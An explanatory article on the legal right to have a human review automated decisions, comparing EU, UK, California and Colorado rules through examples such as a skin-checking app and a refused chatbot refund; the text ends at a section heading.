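# The right to appeal to a human against automated decisions in medicine and customer service

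## What an appeal to a human means and who has proposed it

A right to appeal to a human lets someone affected by an automated decision have a person reconsider it and, if it was wrong, change it. An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes or effectively determines. Examples include a diagnosis tool classing a rash as harmless, an insurer's claims software denying payment for an operation, and a shop's chatbot denying a refund. Legislators have written versions of the right since the 1970s. *The right to human decision* (2026) lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among those that have endorsed one, with relatively little public attention.

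The strongest form of the proposal would let anyone an automated service deals with reach a human who has the power to change the result, however small the matter. In *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (2026), the consumer advocate Christopher Elliott asks for roughly this in commerce. He wants a federal law that gives customers free access to a real person with authority to decide, in every consumer transaction. The American consumer group Public Citizen goes nearly as far for medicine in *Regulating AI in Health Care* (2024). It wants patients and their doctors to be able to appeal to a human whenever an AI system makes a health decision that may affect the patient.

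Suppose a woman photographs a dark mole on her calf with a skin-checking app from her health service, and the app classes it as harmless, but she is not convinced. Under the strongest proposal, she could press a button to reach a dermatologist or trained nurse, who would look at the photograph, ask about things the app doesn't ask about, and be able to order a biopsy. The duty to provide that person would fall on the deployer (the organisation that uses the system on people, here the health service) rather than the developer that built it. But the button helps her only because she doubted the result, and a patient with the same mole who believed the app would have no reason to appeal.

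### Four demands under one name

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) describe a range of roles that people can play in automated systems and warn regulators against adding a person carelessly. Proposals for a right to a human tend to conflate four of these roles.

Human sign-off means that a person approves the system's output before the decision takes effect, whether or not anyone objects. A dermatologist, for example, would confirm every "harmless" result before the patient saw it. This protects patients who would never have complained, but it takes up a clinician's time on every case, including those the software got right.

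A human alternative from the start lets a person skip the automated system, for example by booking an appointment instead of using the app. The person does not have to show that the software made an error, and often it has not made a decision yet. *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, argues for this option on the grounds that some people may legitimately expect a human doctor to diagnose them or a real person to answer at a call centre. It also concedes that not every preference deserves to become a right.

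Escalation is the transfer of a customer from an automated service to a human agent. Pressing zero in a telephone menu is a familiar example. Escalation does not guarantee that the agent has any particular authority, so a company could satisfy a demand for it with an agent who can only read the chatbot's policy aloud.

A human appeal route lets a person affected by an automated decision object to it and have it reconsidered by a human who can change it. Its value depends on whether the person gets meaningful human review, in which a trained reviewer looks at the evidence, has authority to overrule the system and does not simply adopt its output.

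Some documents do separate the demands. *Data Justice in Practice* (2022), a guide for developers, lists a right to have a person review AI decisions and, as a separate item, a right to choose contact with a human over a robot. *The right to human decision* adds a stronger demand than any of the four, a right to exclude machines entirely from certain kinds of decision. Such a prohibition would leave no automated decision to appeal against.

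An organisation can offer an appeal to a human without providing it. Elliott describes how hackers emptied Amy Pollick's PayPal account. The company's automated assistant offered to connect her to a human, but when she typed "Yes", the same offer appeared again. This happened four times. She wrote to PayPal's executive office and got no reply. PayPal returned her $125 after Elliott contacted the company on her behalf.

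### The decisions at issue and their mistakes

Diagnosis tools classify a patient's condition, and triage tools rank how urgently the patient needs care. Either can miss an illness, so that a sick person goes home reassured, or raise a false alarm, so that a healthy person faces tests, worry and perhaps treatment. Researchers measure these errors separately, using sensitivity, the share of ill people a test flags, and specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. An appeal suits false alarms better than missed illnesses, because further tests usually follow a false alarm anyway and the patient has reason to question the result.

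In prescribing, the software may propose the wrong drug or dose, miss an interaction, or block a drug the patient needs. The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a white paper the Biden White House published in 2022, describes a real case in which a hospital's software confused a woman's medication history with her dog's, and the hospital denied her pain medication. Even after she traced the mistake, the doctors were afraid to override the system, and she went without relief. She had access to humans the whole time, but they lacked the confidence or the authority to overrule the software.

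Coverage decisions are first about money, but they soon affect health. Many depend on prior authorization, meaning that the insurer has to approve payment before treatment. People complain when an insurer wrongly refuses care that the patient needs and the policy covers. Public Citizen counts automated denials in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US public insurance for older people, among the first worries about AI in health care. Software can also approve treatment that a patient does not need, but nobody appeals those approvals.

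Customer service software decides on refunds, fees, bookings and whether an account stays open. It may mistakenly refuse money that the company owes or lock out an honest customer as a suspected fraudster. Most such losses, unlike the harm from a late cancer diagnosis, can be reversed, since the company can pay the refund later. An account closure is harder to put right if the customer's rent was in the account. The Blueprint describes a similar case in government, where a fraud detection system for unemployment insurance wrongly flagged people whose files had slight discrepancies. They had wages withheld and tax refunds seized with no chance to explain themselves to a person.

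### History of the proposal

The legal idea began in France. The French Senate's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), the final text of the data protection law of January 1978, barred administrative and private decisions that assess a person's conduct from being based solely on an automated profile of that person. Courts could not base such decisions on a profile at all. The next article gave everyone a right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them, but it did not specify a human who would hear the objection.

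Few countries copied the rule until the European Union (1995) put a version into its data protection directive. Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to a decision with legal or otherwise significant effects if it was based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. A company could still decide by machine when entering into or performing a contract, provided that it granted the person's request or took suitable measures to protect the person's interests, such as letting them "put his point of view". The text again mentioned no human reviewer, though the drafters had one in mind. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) quotes a 1992 commentary in which the European Commission accepted that a bank might lend on an automated score alone, but suggested that after a negative score it should make a "flesh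 and blood" study of the case before giving its final answer.

Bygrave compared the article to a house of cards, because the right fell away if any one of its conditions failed. He thought that purely physiological data, such as a blood type, would probably not count as "personal aspects" unless combined with facts about a person's character. On that reading, the right would not have covered an app that judged moles from photographs. He also imagined a bank customer who accepts an automated loan offer without knowing that a fuller assessment would have produced a better one. The customer is content with a faulty decision, and the directive's exception for requests that the company has granted could well cover it. A falsely reassured patient is in much the same position.

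Authorities hardly enforced the rule before the General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2022), a think tank. The regulation gives Europeans a right to human intervention.

In March 2018 the Villani Mission, a French government inquiry led by the mathematician and legislator Cédric Villani, published a report that covered public services moving online. Some 12 million people in France had trouble with common administrative procedures at the time. The report proposed two rights: to know whether one is dealing with a civil servant or a virtual assistant, and to request help from a human when the service errs or causes a problem. The second right is escalation in the terms used above. Unusually, the report also recommended that administrations work out what percentage of a service's initial budget, of the savings from automation and of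 staff time should go to human assistance. It offered this method to private firms as a model.

The Blueprint of 2022 combined all four demands in one principle, "human alternatives, consideration, and fallback". People should be able to opt out of an automated system in favour of a human "where appropriate", reach a person quickly when the system fails, and contest its effects on them. In high-risk situations, including medical care, the system should not act without human consideration. The Blueprint is more detailed about operations than its predecessors. When a decision is reversed, the change has to reach every part of the system, and the organisation has to undo whatever the old decision had already caused. Operators should publish average and maximum waiting times. Staffing should grow with the stakes, so a small refund would justify only a small effort, which makes the principle weaker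 than Elliott's demand.

Public Citizen's health proposals followed in April 2024. They include separate rights to receive an understandable explanation, to request human review and to appeal to a human, but don't specify how the review and the appeal would differ.

The Blueprint never had legal force, but part of it entered binding policy. According to *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025) by Selbst and Friedler, who helped write the Blueprint, it fed directly into a March 2024 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees how federal agencies run. The memorandum set minimum practices for the agencies' own use of AI. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, as the law firm Wiley described in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025). The Conference Board judged in *Rescinding AI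 Safety Executive Order* that the Blueprint was probably no longer operative, and the text is now on an archived copy of the Biden White House website.

The memorandum fared better than the order. OMB replaced it in April 2025 with one that kept much of the structure but gave less priority to bias and equity, as Friedler and Selbst show. Agencies must still meet minimum practices for "high-impact" AI or stop using it, unless a senior official grants a waiver. The category covers systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety, with or without human oversight. Wiley's summary, *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, lists seven such practices, including offering "consistent remedies or appeals". A version of the appeal therefore survived the change of government for people affected by a federal agency's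 use of AI. The memorandum does not bind private insurers or airlines in dealings with their own customers.

### Reasons and doubts

The simplest reason for an appeal is that software makes mistakes and someone should be able to fix them. The Blueprint emphasizes that however rigorously a developer tests a system, it will fail in some unusual cases. For instance, signature-matching software for postal ballots works less well for voters who have short or hyphenated names or have changed their names. A human can consider facts that a form has no field for.

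Older arguments depend less on accuracy. In 1990, the European Commission defended its first draft of the directive as protecting people's interest in taking part in decisions about them. They lose that chance when an institution looks only at their "data shadow". Bygrave added a concern for dignity, and suggested that being judged by a machine could sometimes be a significant harm in itself. Someone who accepts this would want a human hearing even if the system never erred, whereas a concern for accuracy alone would justify a hearing only if it removed more errors than it introduced.

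An appeal also provides accountability by making a particular person answer for the result. The Commission worried in 1992 that a machine's result looks objective and that officials would give it too much weight, "abdicating" their own responsibilities. People's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it is now called automation bias. Public Citizen wants legal liability to reinforce accountability, with no special immunity for health care providers who relied on AI. Courts already judge a professional's negligence against the standard of care, the conduct expected of a reasonable professional. But automation bias can affect the reviewer on appeal as easily as it affected the first official.

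Companies object first to the cost. Elliott grants that human agents are expensive and that bots handle routine requests such as password resets faster. He replies that customers already bear the burden, as Pollick did when she spent two weeks pursuing her refund. Delay is a separate problem. A review that ends after the patient needed the drug does little good, so the Blueprint calls for immediate human help in time-critical systems, which requires paying trained people to be available.

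The most fundamental doubt is whether the human would decide better. Lobel (2024) argues in *Automation Rights* that the law will have to speed up the use of AI and, under certain circumstances, prohibit human intervention for the sake of fairness, welfare and justice. If a diagnosis tool is more accurate than the doctor who reviews it, some of the doctor's reversals will turn right answers into wrong ones. But average accuracy does not show who would decide appeals better, because patients choose which decisions to appeal and may bring new information. The overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that reviewers reverse wholly or in part, does not show this either. A high rate may mean that the software is bad or that the reviewers are lenient, and it leaves out everyone who never appealed.

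The Blueprint concedes that a human fallback "will not always have the right answer". Sometimes the human has no more discretion than the software. One of Elliott's readers tried to get a member of staff to correct the date of a doctor's appointment. The employee kept repeating the same scripted phrase, and the reader eventually accepted the wrong date.

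## Which automated decisions carry a legal right to human review

None of the main laws on automated decisions in the European Union, the United Kingdom, California and Colorado gives people a right to human review of every such decision. Each law covers a decision only if software had enough control over it and its effect was serious enough. The laws differ in what the person may demand, what the reviewer must do and who enforces the duty. Two examples help to compare them: a consumer skin-checking app that wrongly classes a woman's mole as harmless, and a shop's chatbot that wrongly refuses to refund a customer for a $60 coat that never arrived.

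*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues that the United States should adopt a right to contest AI decisions, in keeping with its tradition of due process. The paper classifies such rights on two scales. One runs from exact rules to broad standards, and the other from rights that govern only procedure to rights that also define a correct result. The laws below are mostly broad standards about procedure. They can oblige a company to reconsider a decision, but they don't define when a customer deserves a refund.

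The Fair Credit Billing Act of 1974, an older American law, comes closer to doing that. It treats goods that never arrived as a billing error and requires the card issuer to investigate a written complaint within fixed deadlines, whether or not software was involved. An American who paid for the coat by credit card may do better by disputing the payment than by invoking any right against automated decisions.

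### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The EU's Court of Justice reads it as a ban in principle, so a company has to comply even if nobody objects. The company may still make such a decision by machine if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law has to supply the safeguards.

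The rule for health data is stricter. A solely automated decision may use such data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and in both cases with suitable safeguards. The maker of the skin-checking app therefore needs the user's explicit consent, not just a contract with her. Once she consents, it must provide human intervention if she asks for it. Article 22 doesn't include the "personal aspects" condition that Bygrave criticized in the 1995 directive.

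Guidelines issued by the EU's data protection authorities in 2018 describe the reviewer, which the regulation itself doesn't do. The reviewer needs the authority and capability to change the decision, and should assess all the relevant data, including anything new the person has sent in. The guidelines apply a similar test to human involvement in the original decision, so a company can't escape Article 22 by having an employee approve the software's results as a token gesture. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took this view in a 2023 case against Uber, which had closed drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber pointed to the employees who had handled the cases, but the court found no proof that their involvement was more than symbolic.

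Two rulings of the Court of Justice have widened the reach of Article 22. One, from December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a score estimating how likely the applicant was to repay. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Otherwise there would have been a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because SCHUFA would not have counted as deciding anything and the bank could not have explained a score it hadn't calculated. A human signature at the end of the process therefore doesn't necessarily take a case outside Article 22.

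Dun & Bradstreet Austria, decided in February 2025, concerned the right to an explanation of an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated credit check found the customer too great a risk. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula would not be enough, although the company might show how different data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy has to give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation. This right is in Article 15, but the Court linked it to Article 22 because people can hardly contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it.

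The woman with the mole probably has a claim if the app controls access to a dermatologist, and an uncertain one otherwise. In SCHUFA, another company relied on the score, but she relies on the app's result herself, so the app's maker could argue that it only gave her information and did not make a decision. That argument is weaker if the app controls access to a dermatologist, because the 2018 guidelines list access to health services among the significant effects.

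It is harder to show that Article 22 covers a refused refund. An Amsterdam court held in 2021 that the article covered automatic fines and deductions by the ride-hailing company Ola, because they affected what drivers were due under their contracts. A customer could argue the same about a refused refund. The shop would answer that the customer still has a legal claim to the money, whatever the chatbot replied, and that a $60 loss is not significant. The case of the 10-euro phone contract suggests that a claim over a small sum can succeed, but that customer had lost access to a service. Article 22 probably doesn't cover most small refunds, but it might cover a refused refund for a family's holiday.

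National data protection authorities handle enforcement and can fine a company up to 20 million euros or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. People can also go to court and claim compensation.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen Article 22 of the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The new wording would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of situations in which companies may make them. It would also let a company justify automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. Under the 2018 guidelines, automation isn't "necessary" if an effective and less intrusive method exists. The proposal keeps the right to human intervention and the rule on health data. It would probably lead to more automated decisions, which would make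 the right to human intervention more important. The GDPR changes are in a separate proposal from the AI Act changes, and both the European Parliament and the Council have to agree to them. Until they do, the existing Article 22 applies.

### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act of 2024 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but doesn't require anyone to reconsider them. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if a human signed off on the decision.

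Article 86 applies to the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, except those that manage critical infrastructure. The list covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits. Diagnostic software is classed as high-risk separately, because it is a product, or part of one, that falls under the EU's Medical Device Regulation and needs an outside body to assess its conformity. Article 86 therefore doesn't cover it unless its use also appears in Annex III. Some health care uses do, including the triage of emergency patients and public authorities' decisions on eligibility for health services. A patient whom software places at the back of the emergency queue could demand an explanation, but a woman whose mole is assessed by diagnostic software could not.

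The Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, including medical devices, so that people can oversee them. This duty concerns the product and doesn't give a patient the right to have her own result reviewed. A chatbot that handles refunds is not on the Annex III list. Someone who believes a deployer has broken the Act can complain to the national market surveillance authority, the kind of body that also deals with unsafe products. The Act phases in its rules for high-risk systems over several years.

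### The United Kingdom and California

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with four new articles, which came into force in February 2026. For most data, a company no longer needs a contract, explicit consent or a special law before it lets software alone make a significant decision. Most of the protection now comes from the right to appeal. The company must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

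The old approach still applies to health data and other sensitive data. If a significant decision is based even partly on such data, software alone may make it only with explicit consent, or where there is both a substantial public interest and a contract or legal authority. The mole app's position is therefore much the same as under the GDPR. The refund's is too, because the threshold of a legal or similarly significant effect hasn't changed.

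A decision is solely automated under the UK act if no human had "meaningful" involvement in it. Parliament left "meaningful" largely undefined. When judging this, a company has to consider how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers may specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. The UK's data protection regulator enforces the rules and can impose fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

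From January 1, 2027, businesses that use automated systems for significant decisions must comply with new rules under California's consumer privacy law. The rules, which *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares with Colorado's, cover a system only if it substantially replaces human decision-making. A business falls outside them, and so need not offer anything further, if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision on that basis.

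A business covered by California's rules must let people opt out of the automated system and have the decision made another way, unless it offers an appeal to a human who has the authority to overturn the result. California in effect treats a human alternative from the start and a human appeal as substitutes, although they protect different people. The appeal is likely to be cheaper for the business, since only people who object use it. Some hiring and admissions tools need neither if they work for their purpose and don't unlawfully discriminate.

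According to Zweifel-Keegan, the rules cover only businesses that have about $28 million in annual gross revenue, process the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. The decision must also provide or deny a service in finance and lending, housing, education, employment or health care.

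It's unclear whether a wrong "harmless" result denies anyone health care. Even if it does, the privacy law exempts medical information covered by California's medical confidentiality act, which extends to many health apps. The coat refund isn't in any of the five areas. A separate measure, AB 1609, concerns reaching a person in customer service. The California Privacy Protection Agency and the state's attorney general enforce the rules, and consumers can't sue over a refused appeal.

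### Which decisions Colorado covers

Colorado has the most detailed American version of the right. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed in May 2026, applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. It replaced a broader 2024 act that never took effect. According to the law firm Jones Walker in *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), the legislature dropped the duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, annual impact assessments, and the duty to report problems to the attorney general. It kept individuals' right to human review on appeal, but changed the condition from "technically feasible" to "to the extent commercially reasonable".

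With fewer duties to prevent errors, more depends on correcting them one at a time. The new act compensates in part by covering more than fully automated decisions. It applies if a system's output "materially influences" a decision, meaning that it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Ranking, scoring or recommending can be enough. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) points out that a company can exempt itself in California by having a human check each output, but not in Colorado.

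The decision must concern education, employment, housing, financial or lending services, insurance, health care, or essential government services and public benefits. It must also have an adverse outcome, which generally means that it denies, ends or materially reduces someone's access to a service or opportunity, or imposes terms so much worse than other people's that they limit access. The company then has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language and to explain the person's rights, which include correcting inaccurate data and requesting meaningful human review.

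Health care is on the list, but exemptions exclude most medical decisions. The act's main duties don't apply to medical devices that the federal Food and Drug Administration oversees, or to "covered entities" under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, which include most hospitals, doctors and health plans. Health-care providers get the HIPAA exemption only if they operate from a location in Colorado, so a telehealth company that treats Coloradans from another state may have duties that a Denver hospital doesn't. Insurers subject to Colorado's separate law on their use of algorithms count as compliant with the act in their insurance business.

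The woman could therefore argue that the skin-checking app's result had reduced her access to care only if the app were outside the FDA's oversight and its operator outside the HIPAA exemption. If the app merely reassured her, the operator would still have a good defense, because the app had denied her nothing. A hospital that uses a covered system to decide whether a patient qualifies for discounted care must tell her how to request human review where that is available. Because of the exemptions, it has no such duty under this act when software helps to diagnose her.

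The refund isn't covered either, because buying a coat isn't in any of the covered areas and the legislature expressly excluded routine "customer service triage". A payment company's decision to close a customer's account comes closer to being covered, since the August draft of the implementing rules counted "transmitting or exchanging funds" as a financial service. But if the company closed the account to prevent fraud, it could invoke a separate exclusion for fraud-prevention technologies. That would exclude many of the cases in which honest customers lose access to their money.

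### What a reviewer in Colorado must do

The act's definition of meaningful human review closely matches the one given earlier, including the requirement that the reviewer not "default to the system output". The deployer chooses the reviewer, who also needs enough information to understand the output's purpose and limitations, the kinds of data that went into it and the main factors behind it. The developer doesn't have to reveal source code or other trade secrets to meet this requirement.

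Rule 7.7 of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, in the draft of August 2026, adds detail on human review. Whenever feasible, the reviewer should be someone who didn't make the original decision and doesn't work under the person who did. The worse the consequences, the more expertise the reviewer needs. The deployer must protect the reviewer from retaliation and from influence by senior management. The person asking for review must be able to explain what is wrong and submit new evidence. The deployer has 10 days to acknowledge the request and 45 days to complete the review, and where possible it must suspend the adverse outcome in the meantime.

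Under the draft, the reviewer's task depends on the kind of error. If the system seems to have malfunctioned, the reviewer may have it corrected and run the decision again. If it lacked important information or the case was unusual, the reviewer should look at the new evidence. In one of the draft's examples, a landlord won't renew a lease because software predicts that the tenant won't pay the rent. The data include violations of the rental agreement but don't show that an investigation had cleared the tenant of some of them. Running the same software again would be pointless, so the reviewer has to consider the tenant's evidence.

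Another example demands less of the reviewer. A shop uses software to decide on a store credit card and turns down a customer whose credit score is below the threshold. The reviewer can stop after confirming that the software worked as intended, without a substantive look at the underlying evidence. This is hard to reconcile with the act, under which a reviewer considers the available relevant primary evidence. It also limits what an appeal can achieve, because a badly chosen threshold would pass review as long as the software applied it correctly.

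The reviewer's reasons are a better guide to whether a review was meaningful than a full reversal. The August draft treats a full reversal as a sign of meaningful review, but it is as weak a sign as a high overturn rate. Under the draft, the deployer must state what kind of review took place, which factors the reviewer considered and why they upheld or overturned the decision. These reasons must address the person's evidence and not just repeat the system's general logic. The deployer must also record the reviewer's training, the evidence available and the time of the review.

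The same draft barred automated decision-making technology (ADMT) from assisting the review in any way. The Department softened this in an interim draft on October 6. Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that ADMT may not perform the review, but that other tools may assist if they only summarize, organize, translate, draft, route or present information. The change may be smaller than it looks, because the act already excludes tools used solely for those purposes from its definition of ADMT. But companies now had explicit permission to give a reviewer an automatically written summary, and a summary that leaves out an important document can mislead a reviewer much as a wrong score would.

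The interim draft also allowed a company to hire outside reviewers, provided that it remained accountable, didn't influence individual results, and supervised only the contractor's administration and performance. This could help small companies that employ no suitable expert. It also creates a possible conflict of interest, since the company pays the reviewer and decides whether to renew the contract.

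### When review is commercially reasonable

The act doesn't define "to the extent commercially reasonable", so the Department had to. The August draft lists seven factors:

- the type of review required
- the magnitude of the harm
- whether the outcome is reversible
- the value of reviewing the available primary evidence
- the deployer's size and capacity
- the marginal cost and technical feasibility of the review
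- the availability of qualified reviewers

No single factor decides whether a review is commercially reasonable, so the deployer has to weigh them together. If it refuses a review, it must show with specific evidence that the review would not be commercially reasonable. General complaints about the cost of human staff would not be enough. The draft presumes that review is reasonable if the harm is a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need. The October draft named food, shelter and required medical care as examples. The deployer can rebut the presumption by showing that a review is technically or financially impossible or could not change the outcome.

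The act covers neither the mole nor the coat, but both cases show how the factors could work. The $60 loss is small and reversible, which favours the shop, though an employee could settle the matter cheaply by checking the courier's delivery record. A missed melanoma may be fatal, so a second look could be very valuable, but it requires a dermatologist, and a small app company may not have one. The cost factors are therefore most likely to support refusing review where good review needs scarce experts, as it often does in medicine. The presumption for basic needs offsets this only for the gravest harms.

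The deployer is the first to apply the test to its own decision. A person who disagrees can complain to the attorney general but can't sue under the act. The burden of proof therefore matters most once the attorney general investigates, so the state's capacity to investigate is important. The Colorado General Assembly gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year of implementation, assuming it would need an additional 0.4 of a full-time position.

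### Objections, final rules and the court order

Businesses objected more to the act's breadth than to its cost test. SIFMA (2026), the trade association of the American securities industry, approved of the August draft's response deadlines and its treatment of "commercially reasonable", which followed SIFMA's earlier recommendations. But financial firms use software to pick out accounts or transactions for a human to examine, and SIFMA argued that this sorting should not count as materially influencing the human's decision.

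The October draft presumes that an output about an individual, such as a score or recommendation, materially influenced a decision if the decision agrees with it and either the decision-maker reviewed the output or the output screened the information available to the decision-maker. The company can rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the decision-maker independently analysed substantial evidence. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, objected that this confuses correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer who reaches the same conclusion as an accurate tool on independent grounds would trigger the presumption every time.

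The objection has some force, because agreement alone can't show whether the reviewer thought independently. But automation bias produces the same pattern of agreement, and a regulator can't observe the reviewer's reasoning. The company has the records that could distinguish independent judgment from automation bias, which is a good reason to make it produce them. The presumption also does less harm than the objection suggests, because it doesn't make the decision unlawful. It requires the company to give notice and, if the outcome is adverse, to offer a review.

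Crenshaw also called the human review rule more prescriptive than the act, asked for at least 12 months to comply after the final rules were published, and criticized the Department for not publishing a quantitative cost analysis. The Department had answered earlier requests for more time in a letter accompanying the October draft, saying that the attorney general would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" and use discretion while companies adapted. Crenshaw pointed out that such a statement doesn't bind later enforcement decisions. At the October 26 public hearing, business groups again criticized the short timetable and possible conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The privacy group EPIC, with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, pressed for stronger rules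 instead.

The Department adopted final rules on November 19. According to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the factors still include harm to the consumer, the cost and feasibility of review, and the availability of qualified staff. A company that refuses a review must still justify the refusal with specific evidence. The rules also extend financial services to include loan servicing and debt collection. Material influence remains a broad concept. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) gives the example of a hiring manager who looks at an automated ranking and mostly interviews the top candidates. The ranking may have materially influenced the result for everyone else.

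Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that after the rules are adopted, the attorney general first issues an opinion on them, and they become final 20 days after publication. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and must normally give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing, unless the company broke the act knowingly or repeatedly.

A lawsuit delays enforcement further. The AI company xAI sued over the 2024 act in April 2026, and the US Justice Department moved to join on its side. On April 27, at the request of both xAI and the attorney general, the federal court issued an order that also covers any replacement for the 2024 act. According to Jones Walker, the order gives xAI 28 days after final adoption of the rules to ask the court to block the act, and the attorney general may not investigate or prosecute violations that occur up to 14 days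 after the court rules on that request. If the 28 days run from November 19, they end on December 17.

The duties still begin on January 1, 2027, despite the order. From then on, a company that turns down a tenant or borrower based on a score must offer a human review if one is commercially reasonable. But if the company refuses to offer a review during the period the order covers, the person can't sue under the act and the attorney general can't pursue the case.

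## Reaching a person in customer service

Laws on automated decisions do little for a customer whose $60 coat never arrived. Legislators have begun to address complaints like hers with a different kind of law, which requires companies to connect customers to a person. These laws set out how a customer may ask for an agent and how long the company may take to provide one, but most do not specify what the agent must be able to do.

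### Where a complaint gets stuck

Suppose the shop's chatbot refuses a refund because the courier marked the coat as delivered. To speak to a person, the customer first has to find the command that gets her out of the chat. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in *Customer service chatbots* (2026) that simple bots follow a flowchart or search each message for keywords. A request that no programmer anticipated may therefore lead her back to the main menu. A bot built on a large language model will understand that she wants a person however she phrases it, but that doesn't help if the company gave the bot no way to transfer her or instructed it to keep suggesting solutions first.

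The bot may also offer a transfer that never happens, as PayPal's assistant did four times to Amy Pollick. If the transfer works, the customer joins a queue. Rick Chavez Zbur, a California Assembly member, once called a pharmacy about his mother's medication and spent four hours on hold. He told ABC 10, in *California Bill Proposes a 5-Minute Limit on Customer Service Hold Times* (2026), that he drove to the pharmacy with the call still open to show the staff how long he had been waiting. His call didn't involve a chatbot, which helps explain why the law he later wrote also covers telephone lines.

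When an agent picks up, the earlier conversation may be lost. The customer then has to give her order number, prove her identity and explain the problem again, and a transfer to another department can mean repeating it all once more. Passing on a summary of the chat saves time, but an agent who reads "delivery confirmed" may accept that without checking whether the courier's photograph shows the customer's doorstep.

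The last obstacle is that the agent may lack the authority to depart from the delivery record and refund rule that the bot used. Commenting on New York City's plans, Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown, questioned whether human representatives would solve customers' problems if they had to follow scripts or lacked authority, according to National Law Review's *New York City Proposes Sweeping Rules for Automated Customer Service Systems*.

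Moderate failure rates at each stage compound into a high overall rate. If nine in ten customers got past each of five obstacles (leaving the automated system, the transfer, the queue, the lost context and the agent's lack of authority), only about 59% (0.9⁵) would reach someone who could help. A law that fixes only the first and third obstacles would still leave customers to be lost at the other three.

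### How often chatbots resolve complaints

The best-known figures by type of complaint come from the research firm Gartner, which found that chatbots resolved 17% of billing disputes and 58% of returns or cancellations. New York City cited these figures in support of its proposal, according to Under30CEO's *AI Customer Service Rules*. Gartner surveyed 497 customers between December 2022 and February 2023, before most companies put large language models into their customer service, so the percentages are probably too low for current chatbots.

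The gap between the two kinds of complaint may persist after these percentages are out of date. A return follows a rule the company has already written, so software only has to check a date and issue a label. In a billing dispute, the customer says the company's records are wrong, and the bot can usually consult only those records. The missing coat is a dispute of this kind, although it ends in a refund. A more capable model would handle the conversation better, but it would still need other evidence and permission to pay.

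Opinion surveys are easier to find than measurements. In an Ipsos white paper that the Assembly committee cited, 35% of respondents said chatbots solved their problems effectively, 85% said they usually needed a human, and 88% preferred to talk to one. These figures reflect general impressions rather than the results of particular complaints. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's own *Customer service chatbots* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who told a Federal Reserve conference in 2025 that AI could already do everything a support agent could, without mistakes. The committee countered with surveys showing that customers find automated service frustrating, but that doesn't show whether the service gives them the right answer.

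A better study would take similar complaints, send some to a bot and some to agents, and check which customers got the money the company owed them. Neither committee cited such a study. Companies' own resolution rates are a poor substitute, because if a company counts a chat as resolved whenever the customer leaves without asking for an agent, it also counts customers who gave up. Comparing raw figures for bots and agents is unfair to the agents, who mostly get the cases the bot couldn't handle.

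### Companies that brought agents back

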